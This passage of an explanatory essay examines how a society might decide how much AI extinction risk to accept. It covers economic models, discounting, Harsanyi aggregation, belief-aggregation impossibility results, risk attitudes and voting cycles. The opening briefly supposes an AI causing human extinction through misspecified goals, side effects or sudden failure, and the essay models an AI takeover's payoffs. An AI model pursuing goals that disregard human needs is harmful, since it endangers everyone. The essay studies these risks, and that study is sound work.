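An AI could cause extinction without being hostile. It might pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal to them. Side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed. The AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

In the main calculation, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and a takeover that goes well raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept. It also shows how long the faster growth would have to last for the planner to accept certain extinction at the end of it.

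| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which gives a threshold of 0.28%. With the same γ, the planner never accepts the takeover if the risk of extinction keeps rising as consumption grows.

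Jones's planner also has bounded utility, but at a γ of 2 it accepts a risk thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's planner does. Much of the difference comes from how good life already is in each model. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, life is worth nothing at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a γ of 2, this gives them 99.998% of the highest possible utility, so even infinite wealth could add almost nothing. In Jones's formula, the average American has 6/7 of the maximum, or about 86%.

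A ratio of 47,000 seems far too high. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people presumably still find life worth living. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 9% instead of 0.28% when γ is 1.5. The planner would still be cautious, but many published estimates of AI risk would fall below the threshold.

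### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

The right amount also depends on what the money can achieve. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction that takes effect after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

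Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effect of safety spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending on this scale therefore depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows.

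Growiec and Prettner also calculate the most that people should pay to eliminate the risk completely, which gives much larger figures. With a γ of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If today's consumption is 50 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times, the figure is still 75%. The case for paying heavily to remove the risk therefore depends less on the assumed starting level of consumption than the threshold does.

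### Counting future generations

Most of these calculations give little weight to people who will live centuries from now. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, gave them full weight. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe. Each year of delay loses many of those lives, but extinction would lose them all, so he concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.

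Suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A planner who counts every generation equally would therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to get that reduction.

The best delay is usually much shorter, because research would reduce the risk long before then. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the planner with a billion years at stake waits about 160 years, while the planner who counts only people now alive waits eight months. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first planner waits about 1,400 years and the second launches immediately. Slower progress on safety thus makes the first planner wait longer and the second launch sooner. These figures leave out the chance that something else destroys humanity during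 the wait.

Giving the future more weight can make a planner either more or less cautious. Jones lowered the discount rate in his model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2. When AI had no effect on the death rate, the risk threshold fell from 7% to 3%, because ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the same benefits and extinction would destroy a future the planner now valued more. When AI halved the death rate, the threshold rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

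The 91% figure depends partly on population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, and the threshold is 50%. Both examples assume that refusing the gamble means giving up longer lives for good. A planner who can wait for safer AI can still obtain longer lives for later generations. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the corrected version revealed cases where pausing is the best choice.

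### Objections to counting the future

Discounting can make the distant future almost irrelevant. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about 5% as much as one today. The economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, because the date on which someone enjoys a benefit doesn't change how good it is for them.

Humanity might die out from causes other than AI before the benefits arrive. This is a good reason to discount those benefits, but only at a low rate. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more, counting only natural risks, and think that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even an expected lifespan of 3,000 years would justify a rate of only about 0.03% a year.

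Discounting the future little or not at all can also cause a problem. In some of Growiec and Prettner's calculations with unbounded utility and a low discount rate, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so the planner cannot rank the two options.

Other critics doubt that possible people should count at all, since someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. But this person-affecting view faces what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't have existed under a different policy. A planner who counts only people who will exist whatever happens would have no reason to leave those later generations a habitable planet. Adding up the wellbeing of all possible people, however, leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough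 population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

A planner can compromise by giving future people some weight. When Jones counts a future population the same size as today's, the best level of safety spending in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the full value of the distant future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

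When the stakes are very large, tiny probabilities can also determine a planner's choice. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. A planner who only adds up lives would sacrifice nearly everyone now living for that reduction, provided enough people survived to continue the species. Jones's planner with unbounded utility has the opposite problem and would accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of infinite consumption.

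The planner could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but would then ignore a large risk if it were divided into enough small ones. Putting a ceiling on the total value of lives avoids this, but the value of saving future generations might then depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. The treatment of tiny probabilities matters less for the decision to launch superintelligence, where many researchers put the risk at several percent, than for small safety projects that might each change the risk by only a millionth.

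### Who sets the planner's values

Even if humanity is treated as one agent, someone still has to choose the curvature of the planner's utility function, its discount rate and whose lives count, and each of these choices can reverse the decision about how much risk to accept. The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* also identifies a more basic assumption, that society can make a collective decision about AI, and calls it "a big if!"

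People with the same values can disagree about how much AI risk to take if they consume different amounts. In Jones's first model, with a γ of 2 and an annual risk of 1%, the planner would run the AI for 4.5 years, as would a person with average American consumption. Someone who consumes half as much would run it for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, because extra income is worth more to them. Someone who consumes twice the average would never start it.

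Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and company executives will probably make the actual decision. In their view, these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk, which a γ of 1 or less may partly reflect. In their main calculation, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable chance of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

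## Combining people's values and probability estimates into one

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, chose the planner's values himself. An aggregation rule can take them from the population instead, along with the probabilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved the best-known result about combining values. His theorem assumes that every individual maximises expected utility, that society does too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option, society prefers it, and if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

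u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, αᵢ is that person's weight, and β is a constant that never affects a choice.

To see why, we can list what each option is worth to each person. If two options have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list. A fair coin flip between two options is worth the average of the two to each person. Society also maximises expected utility, so the flip must be worth the average to society as well. The same holds for biased coins, with the average weighted by the probabilities. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

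Multiplying people's utilities together, for example, doesn't work. Suppose one option is worth 2 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Both products are 0, so the product for a coin flip between the options should also be 0. But the coin flip is worth 1 to each person, so its product is 1.

The theorem applies easily to the eager and contented agents, who value a world without superintelligence at 60 and 90 on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 100 (a successful launch). If they have equal weights, the average is 75, so the pair's risk threshold is 25%.

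But the theorem doesn't require equal weights. A person's utilities represent how that person ranks gambles, and multiplying them all by three leaves the ranking unchanged. If we triple the contented agent's utilities to 0, 270 and 300, the agent makes the same choices, but the pair's threshold falls to 17.5%. Different weights can produce any threshold between 10% and 40%.

Choosing the weights means deciding how much the same outcome matters to different people, which their choices between gambles don't reveal. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the individuals. Even with objective weights, critics doubt that a weighted sum of these utilities measures total wellbeing, because the utilities describe preferences over gambles. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the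 standard objection".

One way to set the weights is to rescale everyone's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The result depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose the contented agent thinks permanent servitude to an AI is as far below death as a successful launch is above it, while the eager agent thinks servitude and death are equally bad. Including servitude raises the pair's threshold for extinction from 25% to 30%, even if both are certain that servitude won't happen. The contented agent's scale must now extend down to servitude, which halves the gap between death and a successful launch, so this agent has less influence because it considers servitude worse than death.

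### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover disputes about AI risk, where people disagree about probabilities as well as values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could combine its members' beliefs, separately combine their values, and then maximise expected utility. They required the group to respect unanimous beliefs and satisfy the Pareto condition. They proved that a group can meet these requirements only if its rule for combining beliefs is dictatorial, meaning it always uses one member's probabilities.

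A private bet shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a new AI system will pass a safety test, while the planner thinks the chance is 50%. Ann can take a bet that will gain her 1 unit of utility if the system passes and lose her 4 if it fails. She expects to gain 0.5, but the planner expects her to lose 1.5. Because the bet affects nobody else, the Pareto condition doesn't allow the planner to oppose it. The planner can comply only by adopting Ann's probability or by giving her utility no weight.

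Compromising on 80% doesn't help, because Ann and the planner would still disagree about a bet that costs Ann 8 if the system fails. She would expect to gain 0.1, and the planner would expect her to lose 0.8. If Bob thinks the system has only a 10% chance of passing, the same argument applies to him. The planner can't adopt both probabilities, so at least one of them gets no weight.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a broader version in 1995 and summarised it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015). If society must follow every strict preference that all its members share, either its probabilities or its utilities must match one individual's. If society must also adopt any preference that at least one member holds and nobody opposes, no combined agent is possible. Both results require technical conditions, including that people's values and beliefs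 differ enough.

Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate helps only a little. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of extinction is between 1% and 10%, and Bob thinks it is between 5% and 20%. A planner who uses the range from 5% to 10% can give weight to both, provided the planner ranks one option above another only when it is better at every probability in that range. But people usually find some numbers in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that the planner must then ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible estimate. If Ann's is 6% and Bob's is 7%, the planner can't respect both under the Pareto condition, and published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than one percentage point.

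### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The impossibility results are much less damaging if society doesn't have to follow every unanimous preference. Mongin argued that it doesn't, because people sometimes prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He called this "spurious unanimity".

Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. Each values winning at 10, losing at −20 and not racing at 0, and each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. The race is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to each country, so both prefer to race. At least one of them must be badly wrong, since they can't both have a 90% chance of winning. If q is the actual probability that the first country wins, the total value of the race is

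q(10 − 20) + (1 − q)(−20 + 10) = −10

The total is −10 for every value of q. A planner who uses a single probability could favour the race only by giving one country more than twice the weight of the other. The countries have opposite preferences about who should win and opposite beliefs about who will, so they agree to race.

Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern one. Some people in the poor country dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. Others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect so little traffic that it will survive. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks this gives an outside organisation no reason to build it, because the organisation can appeal only to people's reasons, which conflict.

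Support for AI development could be spurious in the same way. Some people might support it because they expect AI to replace most human work and look forward to that, while others might support it because they expect AI to remain a useful tool and would hate to be replaced. A planner who counted all of them as supporters would know that one group would be disappointed. Mongin concludes only that their agreement doesn't settle whether the planner should do what everyone wants, not that the planner should oppose it.

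### Counting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, turned this criticism into a rule. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer the duel, and the ordinary Pareto condition would require society to prefer it too. Gilboa and colleagues apply the condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

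They proved that society meets this weaker condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. With equal weights, the planner in the race example gives each country a 50% chance of winning, values the race at −10 and rejects it.

The theorem does not determine the weights, and one person could have all the weight unless further conditions exclude this. The restricted condition also does not directly apply to most decisions on AI, because people rarely agree on the probabilities. The planner has to find suitable weights from how people rank less controversial gambles, and then apply those weights to AI.

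This planner can also overrule people who aren't betting against one another. Suppose the eager agent thinks a launch has a 35% chance of causing extinction, and the contented agent thinks the chance is 5%. Each estimate is below that agent's threshold, so both want to launch. If the planner weights their probabilities equally but gives the contented agent's utilities three times the weight, the combined probability is 20%. That is above the combined threshold of 17.5%, so the planner refuses a launch that both agents want.

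Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different condition that would protect this agreement. They respect a unanimous preference if everybody would still hold it under some shared set of beliefs. If both agents thought the risk was 5%, both would still want to launch, so their agreement counts. The agreement between the two countries doesn't count, because each favours the race only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, and no shared set of beliefs can give both countries such a high chance.

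Even complete agreement about a probability can mislead a planner. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 2% chance of failing. One auditor learns only that the first safeguard has failed, and another learns only that the second has, so both put the risk at 2%. Any average of their estimates is also 2%, but catastrophe is certain. Mongin makes the same point with two people who draw coloured balls from an urn. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that the restricted Pareto condition can therefore conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. The auditors could avoid the error by sharing their findings, but employees of rival AI companies often can't share what they know.

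### Averages and new evidence

Averaging probabilities also causes a problem when new evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether the planner averages before or after updating. Ann and Bob still give the AI system a 90% and a 10% chance of passing its safety test. Ann thinks a system that passes has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while Bob thinks the chance is 50%. The system passes. If the planner now averages their estimates, the combined risk is 30%. But if the planner averages their beliefs before the test and then updates the average by the usual rules of probability, the combined risk is 14%, because Ann gave the pass nine times the probability Bob did and her view now gets nine times as much weight. A planner with a risk threshold of 20% would launch the system under the second calculation but not the first.

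In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) shows that a group that averages this way can't carry out stable plans, and that others can exploit it through a series of bets. He replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one. For two people with equal weight, the planner multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results so that they add to 1. In the example, the combined risk is then 25%, whether the planner averages before or after the test.

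Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states of the world, taking a weighted sum of people's values and a geometric average of their probability estimates is the only continuous method that always updates correctly and satisfies a minimal Pareto condition, which applies only when people agree about the probability of everything. He uses such a weak condition because the agreement that Gilboa and colleagues rely on can be spurious. Two people may both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because she thinks government advisers said so and trusts them, and the other because he thinks they denied it and distrusts them.

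The two kinds of average can give very different estimates of AI risk. If one expert estimates the risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and the geometric average is 9.1%. A geometric average also gives anyone who is completely certain a veto. If a thousand experts say 50% and one says 0%, the combined risk is 0%, provided the last expert has any weight. This seems unwise for real estimates of AI risk, some of which are exactly 0%, though it might be reasonable for an ideal agent who would never rule something out without conclusive evidence.

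A planner can also avoid averaging by keeping a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that, under a Pareto condition for cases where people's tastes don't conflict, the range must be wide enough to include combinations of individual beliefs. Using a range avoids false precision but may leave the planner undecided. If the threshold is 25% and the range runs from 5% to 35%, the planner prefers neither launching nor holding back.

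### An AI system that serves several people

The same problem arises when people build a machine to act for all of them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a robot that divides a cake between two people. One is 90% sure that the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the robot divides the cake equally, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

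A robot that gives each person's utility a fixed weight can't carry out that plan. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change over time if the robot's plan is to be one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The robot judges how well a plan serves each person using that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever better predicts what the robot observes. If the cake is red, equal starting weights become nine to one. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs.

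Mongin's criticism also applies to the cake. Whatever the cake's colour, dividing it equally produces a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person produces 30. Like the two countries, the two people expect to gain from a deal that reduces the total by 10. A robot that followed their wishes would also race if it acted on behalf of both countries.

A person who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to benefit. The robot could still give more weight to people whose predictions about earlier tests came true, but a good record on those tests wouldn't necessarily make someone a good judge of the launch.

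*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the mathematics of combining beliefs to a single neural network, which it models as a group of smaller agents. It treats the probabilities that each agent assigns as representing that agent's goals. It finds that combining these probabilities with a geometric average can't benefit every agent when there are two possible outcomes, but sometimes can when there are three or more.

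### People who dislike risk to different degrees

Two people can agree about every probability and every utility and still make different choices, because one of them cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that does. For a gamble with a good outcome that has probability p and a bad outcome otherwise, the value is

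u(bad) + r(p) · [u(good) − u(bad)]

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the person maximises ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which treats an 80% chance of the good outcome as if it were 64%. The eager agent's risk threshold would then fall from 40% to 22.5%, and the contented agent's from 10% to about 5%.

A combined agent needs an attitude to risk as well as values and beliefs. If the planner uses one attitude for everybody, some people will face more risk than they would choose, while others will miss opportunities they would have taken. The planner could let each person decide whether to take an ordinary risk, but nobody can opt out of the launch of an AI that might kill everyone.

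The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose rules for their society without knowing which member they will be. In the 1950s, Harsanyi assumed that each person would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility, and concluded that they would choose the rules with the highest average utility. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) argues that they ought to be more cautious, so the interests of people who are worse off should count for more.

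This would change Bostrom's calculation considerably. In an earlier example, a successful launch gave half the population 1,400 years of life and left the other half with 40, and the planner accepted a risk of up to 94%. If we treat these lifespans as certain, someone behind the veil who used r(p) = p² would accept a risk of at most 68%.

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that Buchak's method can go against people's unanimous preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a life worth 100, and Ann can have a treatment with an 80% chance of raising her life's value to 160 and a 20% chance of killing her. The treatment doesn't affect Bob. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0.64 × 160 = 102.4 to Ann, so she wants it. If the treatment is allowed, someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob has a 90% chance of at least 100 and a 40% chance of 160. That person values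 allowing it at 0.81 × 100 + 0.16 × 60 = 90.6, which is less than the 100 guaranteed without it, and so would forbid it.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects the idea that people choosing rules for a society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, as did Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous. If they are right, it is a mistake to combine everyone's prospects into one person's gamble, however cautious that person is.

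### Who bears the risk

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't allow for fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a planner who thinks giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob must also think tossing a coin for it is no better. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance.

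Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains that anyone who cares about equality has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Diamond's approach keeps the Pareto condition and tries to make people's expected utilities more equal, but society then no longer maximises expected utility. A planner who follows this approach might keep tossing the coin, because each time it favours Ann, the planner again has to choose between giving her the medicine and tossing. The planner can stop by remembering that Bob has already had his chance, but then the value of an outcome depends on how it came about.

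The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers what an AI acting for humanity should maximise. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The post argues against adding a term for equality, because Harsanyi's assumptions are so basic that they should override intuitions about fairness. But Diamond's example is a reason to doubt one of those assumptions, so the assumptions can't settle the dispute by themselves.

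Extinction would kill everybody, so the risk already seems equal, but the benefits might not be. If life-extending medicine reached only half the population, Harsanyi's planner wouldn't care whether it went to the rich or to the winners of a lottery, as long as both policies had the same total utility, while Diamond's planner would prefer the lottery.

Another question is whether it is worse for everyone to die together. Imagine three launches that each kill 800 million of the world's eight billion people on average. The first has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The second gives each person a separate 10% chance of dying, so the death toll will almost certainly be very close to 800 million. The third kills a known tenth of the population. The table shows how four planners would rank them.

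| What the planner cares about | 10% chance that everyone dies | Separate 10% chance for each person | A known tenth dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected utility (Harsanyi) | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Equal chances (Diamond) | Joint best | Joint best | Worst |
| Equal outcomes (Fleurbaey) | Best | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Avoiding very large disasters | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |

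Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between a tenth of people dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies only if people care about nothing except their own survival and value it equally. Fleurbaey prefers the shared risk because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. He evaluates each possible outcome by finding the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. One formula of this kind averages the square roots of people's wellbeing and squares the result. If life is worth 100 and death 0, this formula gives a value of 81 when a tenth of people die, compared with an expected value of 90 for a 10% chance that everyone dies.

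The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found in 1980 that a planner who prefers equal risks can also prefer to gamble with many lives at once, which conflicts with wanting to avoid the largest disasters. Suppose a planner must choose between the certain death of one person and a separate 50% risk of death for each of two people. Both options cause one death on average, but the equal risks have a one-in-four chance of killing nobody and a one-in-four chance of killing both. If the planner prefers the equal risks, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, they must also prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death.

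Many people, as Jones acknowledged, think the chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, so it would be odd to rank it as the mildest of the three launches. Harsanyi's rule can include this view if living people hold it. Somebody who wants humanity to continue gives extinction a lower utility than their own death in a world that survives, and the weighted sum then counts extinction as worse too. Someone who would rather die than outlive their family might rank the options the other way. So the planner would need to know what people want, and can't work it out from the number of deaths.

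## Putting the risk to a vote

Merging people's values into one set requires deciding how much each person's utilities count. Majority rule avoids that decision by giving everyone one vote. Each person compares the risk with their own threshold and votes accordingly, and the majority decides.

### When the median voter decides

Suppose five people agree that launching superintelligence carries a 5% risk of extinction. Their risk thresholds are 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Only the last two would accept that risk, so the group votes 3 to 2 against launching. But the average threshold is about 12%, so a planner who gave everyone's utilities equal weight, on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, would launch.

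The majority follows the median threshold, which is 1%. If the most daring person became willing to accept any risk at all, the average would rise to 22% but the vote would stay the same, so one reckless member can't push the group into a launch. But the vote also doesn't measure how strongly members feel. At a risk of 0.5% the group would launch by 3 votes to 2, even if the two opponents cared far more about the outcome than the three supporters did.

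The five could also vote on a legal limit for the risk. Each would like the limit to match their own threshold, since a lower one would forbid launches they want and a higher one would allow launches they oppose. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Here a 1% limit beats 10% because the three most cautious people prefer it, and beats 0.1% because the three least cautious do.

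The way a vote groups people can still reverse the result. For example, three countries might have three voters each, with two countries favouring a launch by 2 votes to 1 and the third opposing it by 3 to 0. A vote by country would then approve the launch, even though five of the nine people oppose it.

### When every option loses

A real decision about AI has more than two options. Suppose a society can race to launch superintelligence, develop it quickly but pause late to make it safer, or ban it. Three equally large groups rank the options as follows.

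| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Race | Pause late | Ban |
| Gradualists | Pause late | Ban | Race |
| Opponents | Ban | Race | Pause late |

The opponents might rank a late pause last because they think it would create most of the danger and then let a less careful rival launch first.

Optimists and opponents prefer racing to pausing, so racing wins that vote by two to one. Pausing beats a ban by the same margin, and a ban beats racing. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences violate transitivity, which a single-agent model requires.

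If the society votes on two options at a time, the result depends on the order.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or pause | Race | Race or ban | Ban |
| Pause or ban | Pause | Pause or race | Race |
| Ban or race | Ban | Ban or pause | Pause |

If voters back the option they prefer in each round, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. But when the first vote is between racing and pausing, optimists who foresee a ban can vote for the pause, which would then beat the ban in the final and give them their second choice instead of their third. A chair who wants a ban and expects this can keep racing out of the first vote. Gradualists and opponents, knowing that a pause would lose to racing in the final, would then vote for the ban in both rounds.

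The cycle arises because the opponents like a late pause least, even though it lies between racing and a ban. If they ranked it second, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked and the pause would beat both alternatives.

Adding a second issue can cause cycles even if nobody has an unusual view about risk. Suppose the groups also vote on how to divide the gains from superintelligence, and each wants as much as possible. A split of 60% for optimists, 40% for gradualists and nothing for opponents loses to 0–60–40, because gradualists and opponents both gain. That split loses to 40–0–60, which loses to 60–40–0.

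Requiring more than a simple majority can help. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which a 64% voting threshold prevents any alternative from replacing the average voter's favourite. These conditions don't always hold. In the earlier example, four of the five voters (80%) would replace a 12% limit on risk with a 10% limit.

Cycles may also be uncommon. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle in a large group is about 9%, and real opinions usually have more structure than that. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several researchers who think cycles are rare in practice, but adds that the field hasn't settled the question.

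### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting procedure can't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no aggregation rule based on people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
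- **Weak Pareto:** the group follows every unanimous strict preference.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what humanity wants to do about AI. Others reply that a good procedure doesn't have to meet all of Arrow's conditions.

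Some of Arrow's conditions are worth keeping. Starr and Kravitz (2009) point out in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that a society could drop non-dictatorship by appointing a king, or weak Pareto by writing a fixed ranking into its constitution. For AI, the equivalents would be letting the head of one company decide, or banning superintelligence permanently whatever people came to want.

Slightly relaxing the requirement for a full ranking doesn't achieve much, even though this requirement looks easier to relax because a society needs only a decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that an oligarchy decides if the group's strict preferences must still be transitive, its indifference need not be, and the other conditions hold. The group prefers an option whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can block a preference they oppose. AI policy would work roughly like this if it needed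 the agreement of the United States and China, and nobody else.

Independence is a better condition to drop. The Borda count drops it by giving points for each place in a voter's ranking. Suppose 40% of voters are optimists, 35% are gradualists and 25% are opponents. Majority voting still produces a cycle. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the pause gets 110 points per 100 voters, racing gets 105 and the ban gets 85, so the pause wins.

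Such a rule rewards dishonesty. If ten of the 40 optimists pretend to like the pause least, its score falls to 100 and racing wins with 105, although nobody has changed whether they rank racing above pausing. If all 40 try this, their least favourite option, the ban, wins with 125. When critics pointed out this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered that his method was for honest people.

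### Grades and strength of preference

Arrow's rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But people can provide more information by grading the options. Suppose the three equal groups give these grades:

| Option | Optimists | Gradualists | Opponents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Good | Terrible | Poor | Poor |
| Pause late | Acceptable | Good | Terrible | Acceptable |
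| Ban | Terrible | Poor | Good | Poor |

The rankings are the same as before, but the late pause now has the highest median grade. With an odd number of voters, choosing by median grade satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades instead of rankings. Late in his life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover this way of voting.

Grading works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If one voter calls a 10% risk of extinction "acceptable" and another uses the word only for risks below 0.1%, the grades give little more information than the rankings did, and a result much like Arrow's applies again.

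A vote could also reflect how strongly people prefer each option. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough unless the voting rule can also compare them between people. Such a rule could add preferences up as Harsanyi's planner does, but someone would then have to choose the weights that majority voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

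### Talking before voting

Arrow's theorem assumes that people might have any combination of rankings, but discussion could make their preferences more orderly. People only need to see the options as lying along the same line, even if they disagree about which policy is best.

List and colleagues tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. Participants ranked options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along one line. (In the cycle over racing, pausing and banning, the share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.)

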